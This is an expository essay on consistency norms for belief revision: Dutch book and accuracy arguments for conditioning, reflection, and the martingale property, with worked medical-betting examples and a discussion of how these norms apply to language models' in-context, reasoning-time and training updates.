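# Consistency criteria for belief updating in learned systems that cannot foresee their own updates

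## What does it mean to revise beliefs consistently without foreseeing the revision?

Bayesian epistemology is the study of how strongly an agent may believe one thing given how strongly it believes others, and how these degrees of belief should change as the agent learns. The standard rule for changing them assumes that the agent can list in advance what it might learn, which is often not the case. People change their minds for reasons they cannot put into words, or because they have finished a calculation, and a language model revises its probabilities by a process that no programmer wrote down. There is less agreement about what consistency requires in these cases.

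On Monday, a doctor is unsure whether a patient has an infection. A laboratory test is due on Tuesday, and she divides her confidence among four possibilities. The test comes back positive, she learns nothing else, and by the end of Tuesday her confidence in each possibility is as shown in the right-hand column.

| Possibility | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Infection, positive test | 0.24 | 0.10 |
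| Infection, negative test | 0.06 | 0 |
| No infection, positive test | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| No infection, negative test | 0.62 | 0 |

Each column is a valid probability distribution, since no number is negative and the numbers add up to 1. But on Monday the doctor thought that if the test came back positive, infection would be three times as likely as no infection. On Tuesday, after the positive result, she thought no infection was nine times as likely as infection. The fault seems to lie in how she revised her probabilities between the two days.

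### Coherence at one time

The numbers in the table are credences, or degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* treats it as a core norm that an agent's credences at any one time should obey the laws of probability. Credences that obey these laws have static coherence. None is negative, the credences in all the possibilities add up to 1, and the credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true. The doctor's credence in infection on Monday must therefore be 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30.

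Credences also determine expectations. The expected value of a quantity is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the quantity will take that value. If a ticket pays $100 when the patient has an infection and nothing otherwise, its expected value for the doctor on Monday is 0.30 × $100 + 0.70 × $0 = $30.

At a price of $30, the ticket is a fair bet for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general form, in which an agent with credence q in a proposition pays qS for a ticket worth S if the proposition is true. Her net gain is S − qS if it is true and −qS if it is false, so her expected net gain is q(S − qS) + (1 − q)(−qS) = 0. Her credences give her no reason to prefer either side of the bet.

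An agent whose credences break the laws of probability can be certain to lose money on bets that are each fair in this sense. Suppose someone has credence 0.75 in a proposition A and 0.30 in its negation. A ticket that pays $100 if A is true is fair to her at $75, and one that pays $100 if A is false is fair at $30. If she buys both for $105, exactly one will pay, so she loses $5 whether A is true or false. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. According to the Dutch book theorem, every violation of the probability axioms makes one possible. Lehman and Kemeny each proved a converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets at an agent's own prices guarantees her a loss if she obeys the axioms.

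Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, with whom the argument began, took incoherence to be a kind of inconsistency. On that reading, the guaranteed $5 loss is a symptom of the agent having in effect put two prices on the same thing. It doesn't predict that she will actually lose money. She may never meet a clever bookmaker, and she can always decline to bet. Someone who hates the anxiety of gambling might turn down a cheap ticket on a proposition she is nearly sure of. An opponent who took the wrong side of the two bets would give her a sure gain.

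By this test the doctor does well. No Dutch book exists against Monday's credences, and none exists against Tuesday's.

### From one time to the next

The rule that she appears to have broken is conditioning. When an agent learns E and nothing more, her new credence in a hypothesis H should be

P_new(H) = P_old(H and E) / P_old(E).

For the doctor, H is infection and E is a positive test. Her old credence was 0.24 in both together and 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.32 in a positive test, so conditioning would have given her a credence in infection of 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.75. Conditioning sets the credence in possibilities that the evidence excludes to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they add up to 1. Infection was three times as likely as no infection among the possibilities with a positive test, and scaling by a common factor preserves that ratio.

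The laws of probability do not already require this, as the philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out in "Slightly more realistic personal probability" (1967). The axioms connect credences that an agent holds at the same time, and so does Bayes' theorem, which follows from them: P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E). In the doctor's case, every term in that equation is a credence she holds on Monday. She can use the theorem to work out that her *Monday* credence in infection, on the supposition of a positive test, is 0.75. To conclude that her *Tuesday* credence should be 0.75, she needs a further premise about how the credences of one day should relate to those of another.

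The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology lists conditioning as a second norm, which is diachronic (about how beliefs change over time), after a first that is synchronic (about beliefs at a single time). *Conditionalization*, a chapter for *The Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, traces the norm's appeal to the thought that what we learn should reflect what we earlier supposed. That thought is attractive but not yet an argument. The best-known argument involves bets offered before and after the update. J. Dmitri Gallow (2019) observes in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import* that its theorems depend on non-trivial assumptions about which evidence the agent might acquire.

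Diachronic consistency is broader than conditioning. It covers any agreement between the credences an agent holds at different times, or between its present credences and those it expects to have later. Conditioning on E requires that the agent had a credence above zero in E before learning it, and that E is everything the agent learned. An agent that cannot supply such an E cannot condition, but its credences may still change in better or worse ways.

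### Four things an agent may fail to foresee

On Monday the doctor does not know which result the laboratory will send. Conditioning is made for this ordinary kind of ignorance. She can write down both possible results, she has a credence in each, and she can work out beforehand how each would change her opinion. A positive test would raise it to 0.75, and a negative one would lower it to about 0.09. On Tuesday she learns the result and adopts the opinion she has already worked out for it.

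Her own response to the evidence may be harder to predict. Suppose she sees the patient across a waiting room and comes away with a credence of 0.60 that he is infected. Something in his colour or posture changed her credence, but she cannot say what, so no sentence on Monday's list describes it and she could not add one afterwards. Or she may know that she will spend an hour arguing with a persuasive colleague, but have no idea what her credence will be afterwards. A black-box update is a change of credence whose inner workings the agent makes no assumptions about. Two requirements that philosophers have proposed for such updates, reflection and the martingale property, involve only the credences before and after the change.

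An agent can also fail to foresee the outcome of its own thinking. Someone who has checked only that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide 8,051 can sensibly hold a credence of 0.4 that it is prime, because roughly four in ten numbers of about that size that pass those checks are prime. After a few more minutes of division, they find that 83 × 97 = 8,051, and their credence drops to zero even though they have observed nothing new about the world.

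Static coherence already raises a problem here, before any revision. The number 8,051 is necessarily composite, so on versions of the axioms that give credence 1 to all necessary truths, the only coherent credence that it is prime was always 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Dutch books discusses an agent who must post odds on a claim that she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. Any intermediate credence exposes her to a sure loss, but it may reflect her evidence better than a guess of 0 or 1.

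In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity entails the anomalous advance of Mercury's perihelion, the point on the planet's orbit nearest the Sun. Astronomers had known about the anomaly for at least fifty years. The derivation rightly made Einstein more confident in his theory, although it added no astronomical data. The philosopher John Earman, adapting an example from Clark Glymour, used the case against conditioning. If the rule applies only when new evidence arrives, it doesn't forbid arbitrary changes of mind at other times, but extending it to forbid all change without new evidence would also forbid Einstein's justified increase in confidence.

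An agent may fail to foresee which concepts it will acquire, and then it lacks credences in the propositions that those concepts make expressible. A few years before Einstein raised his credence in general relativity, neither he nor anyone else had the theory, so he had no credence in it. Conditioning deletes rows of a table like the doctor's and rescales the rest, but it cannot add a row. If her patient has a disease that nobody has yet described, the doctor can reserve some credence for "something else", but she has little basis for deciding how probable a positive test would be under that heading.

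A weaker form of coherence, which de Finetti and Richard Jeffrey among others defended, allows an agent to have no credence in some propositions, provided that it could assign them coherent credences without changing those it already has. The doctor can therefore be coherent in this sense without having an opinion about the undescribed disease. This condition does not settle what she should think once somebody describes the disease, when she may have good reason to lower some of her existing credences.

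A single change of mind can involve more than one of these failures. Einstein, for example, first acquired a new theory and then learned by calculation what it implied.

### Where a language model's probabilities change

A learned system forms and revises beliefs in a way that training produced and nobody wrote down as an explicit rule. A large language model is one example. It is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets so that the network assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. A spam filter that an engineer programmed to apply Bayes' theorem is not a learned system in this sense, even though it learns from every message, because its rule for revising beliefs is written in its code.

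A language model's probabilities can change while its weights stay fixed. If a user pastes a laboratory report into the conversation, for example, the model's answers about the patient shift. This is an in-context update. Conditioning does not apply directly to it, even though the model assigns a probability to every string it could be given and so seems to cover all possible evidence. The probability of a string is the probability that the text will occur, and a false report can be very probable as text. The network's design also doesn't guarantee that the model's answer about infection after the report will equal the conditional probability computed from its earlier probabilities.

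The probabilities also change while the model reasons. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. Again the weights are fixed, but the model has received no outside information, so the case is closer to factoring 8,051 than to receiving a test result. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studied these changes by letting a model start reasoning, branching it into separate continuations, and questioning each branch independently. They found that the models' beliefs changed meaningfully as they reasoned. "The model's belief" can therefore mean either the belief of the underlying network or that of a particular run partway through its reasoning.

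Further training changes a model's weights, which can alter its answers in every later conversation, including those that contain no trace of the training text. It may also enable the model to draw distinctions that it could not draw before. It is less obvious here than in the doctor's case that the model before the update and the model after it are the same agent.

### What counts as a model's belief

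Criteria for consistent revision apply to numbers, so testing a language model against one requires choosing which numbers to use. Philosophers disagree about whether such systems really have beliefs, but a test can proceed without settling that question if some quantity behaves enough like a credence. Researchers have used the probability the model assigns to an answer token, a probability it states in words or digits, and a judge's rating of the confidence expressed in its text, where the judge is a person or a second model.

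Token probabilities are available without asking the model to describe its own confidence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes a task in which a model has to identify an animal from a series of questions and answers. For each candidate animal, the experimenters ask the model whether the animal fits all the answers so far, and rescale the probabilities of the tokens "Yes" and "No" to sum to 1. They then rescale the "Yes" values to sum to 1 across the candidates. Because this procedure guarantees the sum whatever the network produced, the final probabilities cannot show the static incoherence of failing to add up to 1.

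A deeper worry is that the probability a model gives to "Yes" as its next word depends on the wording of the question and on habits of phrasing in the training text, as well as on anything we might call the model's opinion. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that probabilistic modelling of the world should not be based on token probabilities at all.

The obvious alternative is to ask the model how confident it is. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) uses one prompt that requests a best guess with a probability from 0.0 to 1.0, and another that requests only the guess, for use when confidence is to come from token probabilities or repeated sampling. *From Prompts to Posteriors* likewise switches to stated probabilities for reasoning models. How far to trust the stated figure is an empirical question, and Smolin and Wilder have the most useful evidence on it. They used 500 cases in each of three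 domains: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They gave each model 16 different requests about every case, some for probabilities and others for decisions or bets. They then tested whether a single hidden number between 0 and 1 for each case could explain all the answers. In their statistical model, a stated probability is a noisy reading of the hidden number, and a "yes" in a yes-or-no decision becomes steadily more likely as the number rises.

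The fit was good for highly capable models. A hidden number inferred from one group of answers ranked the answers in another group correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, and stated probabilities were relatively good measurements of it. The fit was worse for weaker models. Their answers to differently framed questions sometimes reflected a common hidden quantity but on different numerical scales, so a model might call an event 60 per cent likely and then refuse a bet on it at two-to-one odds. A Dutch book built from such a model's stated probabilities might consist of bets it would never accept. The good fit for strong models is evidence that their answers to the same case agree, but it does not show that they revise well when the case changes.

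Expressing confidence in words adds another source of error. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a round-trip test for this error. The experimenters give a model a number between 0 and 100 and ask for a matching probability word, then present that word in a fresh query and ask for a number. Each model makes 150 round trips, five for each of thirty starting numbers. The final number can differ from the original because the model uses only a handful of values, or because it converts numbers to words differently from how it converts words to numbers. A judge who has to turn phrases such as "fairly likely" into a score is also affected by this error, and adds its own interpretation of the text.

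These errors matter more for revision than for a single forecast, because a revision is measured as the difference between two readings. If a model rounds its stated probabilities to the nearest multiple of five per cent, a real shift from 0.58 to 0.62 disappears. If its answers vary between runs, two readings can differ even though its belief hasn't changed. And an experimenter who takes the first reading from token probabilities and the second from a stated figure may mistake a difference between the two methods for a change of belief.

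## Why plan to condition on evidence you can list in advance?

Static coherence gives the doctor no reason to adopt on Tuesday the credence she held conditionally on Monday. Hacking doubted that any argument from bets could provide one. The philosopher David Lewis wrote such an argument in 1972 as a course handout. In *Why conditionalize?*, he recalls that he thought the argument was well known, but could not find it in print and had to reconstruct it. Paul Teller published it in 1973, with full credit to Lewis.

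### Selling a bet and buying it back

Suppose the doctor has a second patient. On Monday her credence that his test will be positive is 0.5, and her credence that he has an infection, given a positive test, is 0.8. Conditioning on a positive test would give her a credence of 0.8 that he has an infection, but she plans to adopt a credence of 0.6 instead. A bettor knows her plan but knows nothing about the patient that she does not.

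Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, has the bettor begin by selling three tickets, each at a price that is fair by the agent's present credences. With the doctor's numbers, the tickets are as follows.

| Ticket | Pays | Price on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Infection ticket | $1 if the test is positive and the patient is infected | $0.40 |
| Refund ticket | $0.80 if the test is negative | $0.40 |
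| Side bet | $0.20 if the test is positive | $0.10 |

The infection ticket and the refund ticket together make a conditional bet. The doctor pays $0.80 for a ticket on infection and gets her money back if the test is negative. The side bet brings her total spending to $0.90.

If the test is negative, the refund ticket pays $0.80 and she is down $0.10. If it is positive, the bettor returns and offers her $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if the patient is infected. Her credence is now 0.6, so the price is fair and she sells. She now owes the bettor whatever she collects on her own infection ticket, so the patient's condition no longer affects her finances. She has received $0.60 from the sale and $0.20 from the side bet after spending $0.90, so she is again down $0.10.

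In general, her loss per dollar staked is the gap between her conditional credence and her planned one, multiplied by her credence in the evidence. Here she loses 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 dollars for each dollar staked. If she had planned to adopt a credence above 0.8, the bettor would have bought the conditional bet from her on Monday and sold her a ticket on infection after a positive test.

The argument works only if the bettor can know the agent's plan. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in a proposition and pays $0.60 for a $1 ticket on it. New evidence then lowers her credence to 0.4, so she pays another $0.60 for a $1 ticket on the negation. She has spent $1.20, and exactly one of the tickets will pay $1. Gallow uses this case in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* to show that a perfectly rational agent can suffer a sure loss across time. Nobody who knew only what she knew could have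 arranged the loss beforehand, because the evidence might have raised her credence, and then she would not have bought the second ticket. Lewis's bettor, by contrast, has a strategy that works whatever the evidence turns out to be.

For this reason, *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) states the norm as a requirement on the plan an agent has before the evidence arrives. For each piece of evidence she might receive, she should plan to adopt the credences she now has conditional on it. The norm does not cover what she does on Tuesday if she abandons her plan. The first patient's doctor, whose credence fell from 0.30 to 0.10 after a positive test, therefore violated the norm only if she was already set to respond that way.

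Skyrms, in *Coherence*, extends Ramsey's reading of the static Dutch book to this one. The doctor can bet on infection, conditional on a positive test, in two ways. She can buy the conditional bet on Monday, or put money aside and buy a ticket on Tuesday if the test is positive. Both give her a ticket on infection in the same circumstances, yet she is committed to paying $0.80 for one and $0.60 for the other.

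Skyrms also proved the converse in 1987, that no Dutch strategy exists against an agent who has coherent credences and plans to condition. Suppose the doctor plans to move to 0.8 if the test is positive, and the bettor intends to sell her a ticket on infection for $0.80 in that case. He could produce the same gains and losses by selling her the infection ticket and the refund ticket on Monday. The same holds for any later trade, so he can achieve on Monday alone anything he could achieve over two days. Fair bets made on a single day cannot guarantee a loss to someone with coherent credences, so spreading them over two days cannot guarantee one either.

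These proofs assume a finite list of possible observations, each with a probability above zero. The statisticians David Lane and William Sudderth removed the restriction to finite lists. Observations with zero probability are a separate problem because the formula for conditioning then divides by zero. They are common in scientific models. For example, if a patient's exact temperature can take any value in a continuous range, each single value typically has probability zero. In *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, Rescorla proves both theorems for many such cases, using Kolmogorov's more general definition of conditional probability. The agent still needs to specify in advance what kind of information she will receive.

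### Can she refuse the first bet?

The doctor can foresee that she is certain to lose $0.10 if she buys the tickets on Monday, so perhaps she should send the bettor away. Skyrms attributes this objection to Patrick Maher and says Isaac Levi partly inspired it. Armendt (1992), in *Dutch Strategies for Diachronic Rules*, states the critics' general point that rational agents can violate the rule and still avoid a sure loss, because they know about Dutch strategies.

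Skyrms replies that even if the doctor refuses to bet on Monday, the bettor can still offer her $0.60 for a ticket on infection after a positive test, and she knows that she will accept. On Monday, she thinks that a patient who tests positive is 80 per cent likely to be infected. She would lose $0.40 on the sale if the patient is infected and gain $0.60 if not, so its expected value is 0.8 × (−$0.40) + 0.2 × $0.60 = −$0.20. Since her credence in a positive test is 0.5, refusing to bet on Monday has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$0.20) = −$0.10.

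That equals the sure loss she was trying to avoid. If the bettor adds a tiny premium to each transaction to make it attractive, she even prefers to buy the tickets on Monday, because she then collects more premiums. Refusing gives her a chance of coming out ahead, which the full set of bets does not, but by her own credences that chance is not worth having.

Skyrms answers the objection that the bettor might not bother to return by giving him the same credences as the doctor on Monday and letting him condition on the test result. After a positive test he values the ticket at $0.80, so he would gladly buy it from her for $0.60 whether or not they had dealt before. The doctor can protect herself on Monday by changing her plan to 0.8, which means planning to condition.

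This reply shows that the planned credence would lead her to make bad decisions even without a cunning opponent. *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019) lists an argument from expected pragmatic utility separately from the Dutch strategy argument. Suppose the doctor must decide on Tuesday whether to prescribe a drug that is worth giving only if infection is more than 70 per cent likely. Under her present plan, she will withhold the drug after a positive test, which she already thinks on Monday would be a mistake.

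The remaining disagreement is about how widely the rule applies. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, accepts that rationality requires conditioning under suitable conditions, but denies that it always does. Skyrms agrees, and adds that coherence is not always worth keeping and that the drawbacks of keeping it have to be weighed against the benefits.

### Accuracy in place of money

Even a decisive argument from bets might not show that an agent's credences are themselves faulty. Rescorla notes that exposure to a sure loss is a practical defect, and asks why it should reveal anything more. David Christensen doubts more generally that combining bets made at different times reveals any inconsistency. A second family of arguments doesn't involve money and is based instead on how close the agent's credences will come to the truth.

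Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalization*, argue that conditioning maximizes expected epistemic utility, which is the value of credences from the standpoint of inquiry. If closeness to the truth is what counts, a good plan has low expected inaccuracy:

Expected inaccuracy of a plan = Σ P(w) × I(c_w, w), summed over every possibility w.

P(w) is the agent's present credence in possibility w, and c_w is the set of credences she plans to adopt after receiving the evidence she would get in w. I(c_w, w) is the inaccuracy of those credences if w is true.

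A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared distance from the truth. A credence x in infection has inaccuracy (1 − x)² if the patient is infected and x² if he is not. On Monday the doctor has credence 0.4 in infection with a positive test and 0.1 in no infection with a positive test. If she plans to adopt credence x after a positive test, that part of the plan contributes

0.4(1 − x)² + 0.1x²

to the total. At x = 0.6 this comes to 0.10, and at x = 0.8 it comes to 0.08, the lowest value it can take.

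The general proof has the same form. Each piece of evidence corresponds to a group of possibilities, and the agent can choose which credences to adopt for one group without affecting her choice for another. Within a group, her present credences stand in the same ratios as her credences conditional on that evidence. So her best choice is the set of credences with the lowest expected inaccuracy, calculated using those conditional credences. On the usual measures, a coherent set of credences has lower expected inaccuracy than any alternative when the expectation is calculated using that set. Her best choice is therefore to adopt the conditional credences.

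This argument evaluates the plan by the agent's present credences. In *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, Ray Briggs and Richard Pettigrew (2020) argue for conditioning without relying on those credences to evaluate the plan. They add the inaccuracy of the agent's credences before the evidence to the inaccuracy of the credences her plan gives her afterwards. If her plan departs from conditioning, some other combination of credences and plan has a lower total in every possibility. If she plans to condition, no other combination has a total that is at least as low in every possibility and lower in some.

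The doctor's case illustrates this. For simplicity, we treat all the possibilities with a negative test as one, so she divides her credence among three. We measure inaccuracy as the sum of the squared differences between her three credences and their truth values, which are 1 for the possibility that obtains and 0 for the others. Her present credences are 0.40, 0.10 and 0.50, in the order of the table below. For comparison, a second person has credences of 0.34, 0.17 and 0.49 and plans to condition, so her credence in infection after a positive test would be two-thirds.

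| How things turn out | Doctor's total inaccuracy | Alternative's total inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Infection, positive test | 0.940 | 0.927 |
| No infection, positive test | 1.940 | 1.933 |
| Negative test | 0.420 | 0.405 |

The alternative does better however things turn out. The differences are small, but the doctor could have worked them out on Monday without trusting any of her credences. The argument shows that her credences and her plan are flawed in combination, but not which of the two she should change. She could keep her credences and instead plan to move to 0.8, or keep her plan and revise her current credences.

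All these arguments assume that the agent has a rule or plan for updating. They also assume that she can list the possible evidence in advance as a partition, a set of propositions of which exactly one will be true, and that she can later tell which of them she has learned.

### An agent with no rule

Bas van Fraassen argued in "Rationality Does Not Require Conditionalization" that an agent need not have an update rule, and that a bettor has no Dutch strategy against an agent without one. Suppose the doctor has made no plan. The bettor sells her the same three tickets on Monday, hoping she will value infection at 0.6 after a positive test, but on Tuesday she values it at 0.9. If he buys a ticket from her at that price, she makes a profit of $0.20. If he doesn't buy and the patient is infected, he loses $0.30. Without knowing how she will respond, he cannot choose trades on Monday that guarantee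 him a profit.

Skyrms concedes that Lewis's proof does not show that one must have an updating rule. Gallow likewise observes that an agent disposed to pick her new credences at random is not open to a Dutch strategy. Her immunity depends on how widely her responses vary. If the doctor might end up at 0.5 or 0.7 after a positive test, but never at 0.8 or above, the bettor can still guarantee a profit by preparing for the smaller gap. The agent may also have credences about her later credences, and van Fraassen built a different Dutch strategy on those.

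Having no rule is a weaker defence when the concern is accuracy. By the doctor's Monday credences, adopting a credence of x rather than 0.8 after a positive test adds 0.5 × (x − 0.8)² to her expected inaccuracy. If she expects to land on 0.7 or 0.9 with equal probability, she expects to be slightly less accurate than if she conditioned, although no bettor could be sure of exploiting her. This calculation holds only if the variation is unrelated to whether the patient is infected. If she tends to arrive at 0.9 when he is infected and 0.7 when he is not, perhaps because she notices something in his appearance, her unplanned response could be more accurate than conditioning on the test result, but she would then be responding to more than the positive test.

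Fahiem Bacchus, Henry Kyburg and Mariam Thalos went further in *Against Conditionalization* (1990), arguing that an agent can be rational even if she does not condition. Suppose the doctor discovers on Tuesday morning that her figure of 0.8 came from a table for children, while her patient is an adult. She would be foolish to adopt 0.8 merely because she had planned to. A defender of conditioning can reply that her evidence now includes what she learned about the table as well as the test, so the rule never required her to adopt 0.8. That reply helps her plan only if she had considered on Monday that she might be using the wrong table, and had a view about what to believe if she was. Otherwise the argument for planning to condition neither supports her correction nor counts against it.

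### Evidence that overlaps

The partition requirement is easy to miss because a laboratory test satisfies it, since the result will be positive or negative but not both. Gallow describes an experiment that does not meet the requirement. A room contains an object that is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere. A participant will either see its colour in the light or feel its shape in the dark, but not both. A truthful friend tells her that she will learn either that it is green or that it is spherical, and both are true if it is a green sphere.

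Suppose the agent has a credence of one-third in each of the three possibilities (green sphere, blue sphere, green cube). If she learns "green" and conditions on it, she rules out the blue sphere, and her credence in a green sphere rises to one-half. If she learns "spherical" and conditions on it, she rules out the green cube, and her credence in a green sphere also rises to one-half. A bettor can therefore buy from her beforehand, for about $0.33, a ticket that pays $1 if the object is a green sphere, and sell it back to her afterwards for $0.50. She loses about $0.17 whatever she learns, so conditioning exposes her to a Dutch strategy.

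Gallow uses the case to show that two claims conflict. The first, which the rule of conditioning as usually understood assumes, is that prior credences and evidence alone determine the right response. The second, a premise of Lewis's argument, is that a rational agent is never open to a Dutch strategy. Someone who knows that she will learn whether the object is green or blue faces a partition, so by Lewis's argument she should move to one-half on learning "green". Someone who will learn whether it is a cube or a sphere should likewise move to one-half on learning "spherical". The participant who might learn "green" or "spherical" can start from the same credences, but she will lose money if she responds in both of these ways. To avoid a Dutch strategy, an agent has to consider what she might have learned instead. Gallow leaves open which claim to give up. He concludes that Lewis's argument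 cannot support the rule as usually understood, because anyone who accepts the rule must reject one of the argument's premises.

Matthias Hild and Miriam Schoenfield, among others, propose that she condition on the fact that she learned "green", which is a stronger proposition than "the object is green". Suppose she thinks that, if the object is a green sphere, she is equally likely to learn its colour or its shape. Then her credence that she will learn "green" is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, where the 1/6 is her credence that the object is a green sphere and she will learn its colour. After learning "green", her credence in a green sphere should be (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3, the same as before, so the bettor cannot profit. The Monty Hall problem has the same structure.

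This restores a partition, since she will learn exactly one thing. But it requires her to have credences about how her evidence reaches her, and to recognize what she has learned when she learns it. Gallow doubts that rational agents can always recognize what they have learned, and borrows an example from Timothy Williamson. You glimpse a distant clock with no marks on its face, and learn only that the hand lies within a certain range. You also know that your eyesight is too poor to give you a range that ends exactly where the hand is. If you could always tell precisely what you had learned, you could rule out the ends of the range. You would then have learned something more precise than the range, which contradicts the assumption that you learned only the range.

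Lewis's theorem also assumes that what the agent learns is true, but she may be mistaken about her evidence, for example because a laboratory mixed up samples. *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (2022) proves a version of the theorem for cases in which the proposition she conditions on may be false. She can handle some of these mistakes by planning to condition on "the laboratory reported a positive result", if she could list the report as a possibility separate from the infection.

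### Which assumptions fail for a learned system

In a task built for the purpose, a language model can come close to satisfying all the assumptions. In the animal-guessing task from *From Prompts to Posteriors*, an experimenter could list the possible answers to the next question, ask the model for its credence in each answer and in each animal given that answer, and then give the model one of the answers. A gap between the model's conditional credence in an animal and its credence after receiving the answer would mean the same as the doctor's gap between 0.8 and 0.6.

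Ordinary use violates the requirement of a known partition. The possible input strings do form a partition, since only one can be the model's whole input, but the facts they report may overlap. A user who pastes in a positive test result could have pasted in the patient's temperature, or nothing. How the result should change the model's credence in infection depends partly on why the user included it, as it does for the participant who learns "green". To condition on receiving that exact text, the model would need a joint credence in the infection and the text's arrival. The probability it assigns to the text as a string gives at most its credence that the text would arrive.

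The assumption that there is an update rule still partly holds. While a model's weights stay fixed, its next-token probabilities are a function of its input, so it has an update rule in the sense of a disposition, even if it has no plan. *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* includes a version of the norm for dispositions. An outsider who has run copies of the model may be able to predict its responses, and could use those predictions to build a Dutch strategy. But he would then have information that the model may lack, and Gallow's definition of a Dutch strategy allows the bettor no more information than the agent has. The accuracy argument doesn't require the model to foresee its response. If the model's earlier answers fairly represent its credences, a disposition that departs from those answers has a higher expected inaccuracy by those credences.

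When the model reasons before answering, it usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same input can lead to different final credences. It may also receive no outside evidence on which a plan could depend. Further training can change the weights, and with them the disposition that was supposed to serve as the rule. Rescorla's theorems do not cover memory loss or the acquisition of new concepts, and training can cause both. In these cases the model may have no proposition to condition on, only its credences before and after the change.

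## What constraint remains when the update is a black box?

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey denied that an agent needs a newly learned proposition to justify a change of credence. His position, radical probabilism, opposed the slogan "No probability without certainty" from C. I. Lewis (not the David Lewis of the Dutch strategy), which implies that uncertain opinions must rest on things the agent has learned for certain. Jeffrey wrote that "it can be probabilities all the way down, to the roots" (quoted in Huttegger 2017, *Radical Probabilism*). On this view, the doctor who leaves a waiting room with a credence of 0.60 in infection has done nothing irregular, even if she cannot say what she noticed.

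Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, asks why, given this freedom, anyone should think that such a change is due to new information rather than something arbitrary. If the doctor had come out of the waiting room with a probability of 0.05 or 0.95, she would also have had no proposition to point to.

In Skyrms's model of a black-box update, the agent has credences P1 before the change and P2 after it. Before the change, it also has credences about what P2 will be. Michael Goldstein, quoted by Huttegger (2017) in *Reflection*, held that coherence can guide these opinions even when the agent cannot describe how or why its beliefs will change.

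Some philosophers have distrusted probabilities of probabilities. Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, replies that they may be less problematic than ordinary probabilities. For example, a bet on how confident a doctor will be on Tuesday that a patient was infected can be settled that day, even if nobody ever finds out whether the patient was infected.

### Reflection and the average

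Reflection requires that, for any value a that the agent thinks its later credence in A might take,

P1(A given P2(A) = a) = a.

Suppose the doctor is about to spend an hour arguing with a persuasive colleague. Reflection requires her current credence in infection, conditional on her ending the hour with a credence of 0.7, to be 0.7. She doesn't need to know what the colleague will say, but she must treat the credence she ends up with as a good guide.

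The martingale property follows from reflection and the laws of probability. If the possible later credences are a₁, a₂ and so on, then

P1(A) = Σ P1(P2(A) = aᵢ) × P1(A given P2(A) = aᵢ) = Σ P1(P2(A) = aᵢ) × aᵢ.

The first step divides A according to what her later credence in A will be, and the second applies reflection to each part. Her current credence in A must therefore equal the expected value of her later credence. If she has credence 0.4 that she will end at 0.7, and 0.6 that she will end at 0.2, her current credence must be 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40.

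She can still think her credence will probably go up. At a credence of 0.9, she might give probability 0.9 to a rise to 0.95, but then the remaining 0.1 must go to a fall, to an average of 0.45. She cannot expect a rise on average unless she already has a reason to be more confident.

The converse fails, because an agent can satisfy the martingale property but violate reflection. Suppose the doctor's later credence in infection will be 0.2 or 0.8, and she divides her present credence as follows.

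| | Infection | No infection |
|---|---|---|
| Later credence will be 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Later credence will be 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Her present credence in infection is 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50. The two later credences are equally likely, so their expected value is also 0.50. But her present credence in infection, conditional on her later credence being 0.8, is 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2. She expects her credence to move towards the wrong answer over the coming hour. The average doesn't show this because the two errors cancel.

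### Betting on one's own later credence

Goldstein (1983) and van Fraassen (1984) each gave betting arguments for reflection. Huttegger writes in *In Defense of Reflection* (2013) that van Fraassen's argument has the same form as Lewis's original strategy, except that a proposition about the agent's later credence replaces the evidence.

Let Q be any proposition, and let E be the proposition that the doctor's credence in Q tomorrow will be 2/3. She has credence 1/2 in E but only 1/3 in Q given E, so her credence in both Q and E is 1/6. Each trade below is fair by her credences at the time she makes it.

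| Trade | If her credence moves to 2/3 | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Today she sells, for $1, a ticket that pays $6 if E and Q are both true | +$1, and she owes $6 if Q is true | +$1 |
| Today she buys, for $2, a ticket that pays $4 if E is true | +$2 | −$2 |
| Tomorrow, if her credence is 2/3, she buys for $4 a ticket that pays $6 if Q is true | −$4, and she collects $6 if Q is true | No trade |
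| Total | −$1 | −$1 |

If she makes the last trade, what she collects on Q covers what she owes on it. She loses $1 on a $6 stake whatever happens.

Skyrms's version of the argument explains why the bettor loses money. Tomorrow she will value the ticket on E and Q together at exactly two-thirds of a ticket with the same stake on E alone. If E is false, both tickets will be worth nothing. If E is true, the ticket on E will be worth its full stake, and the ticket on E and Q will be worth two-thirds of that stake. Two assets whose prices will be in a fixed ratio tomorrow should be priced in the same ratio today, but today she prices the ticket on E and Q at one-third of the ticket on E.

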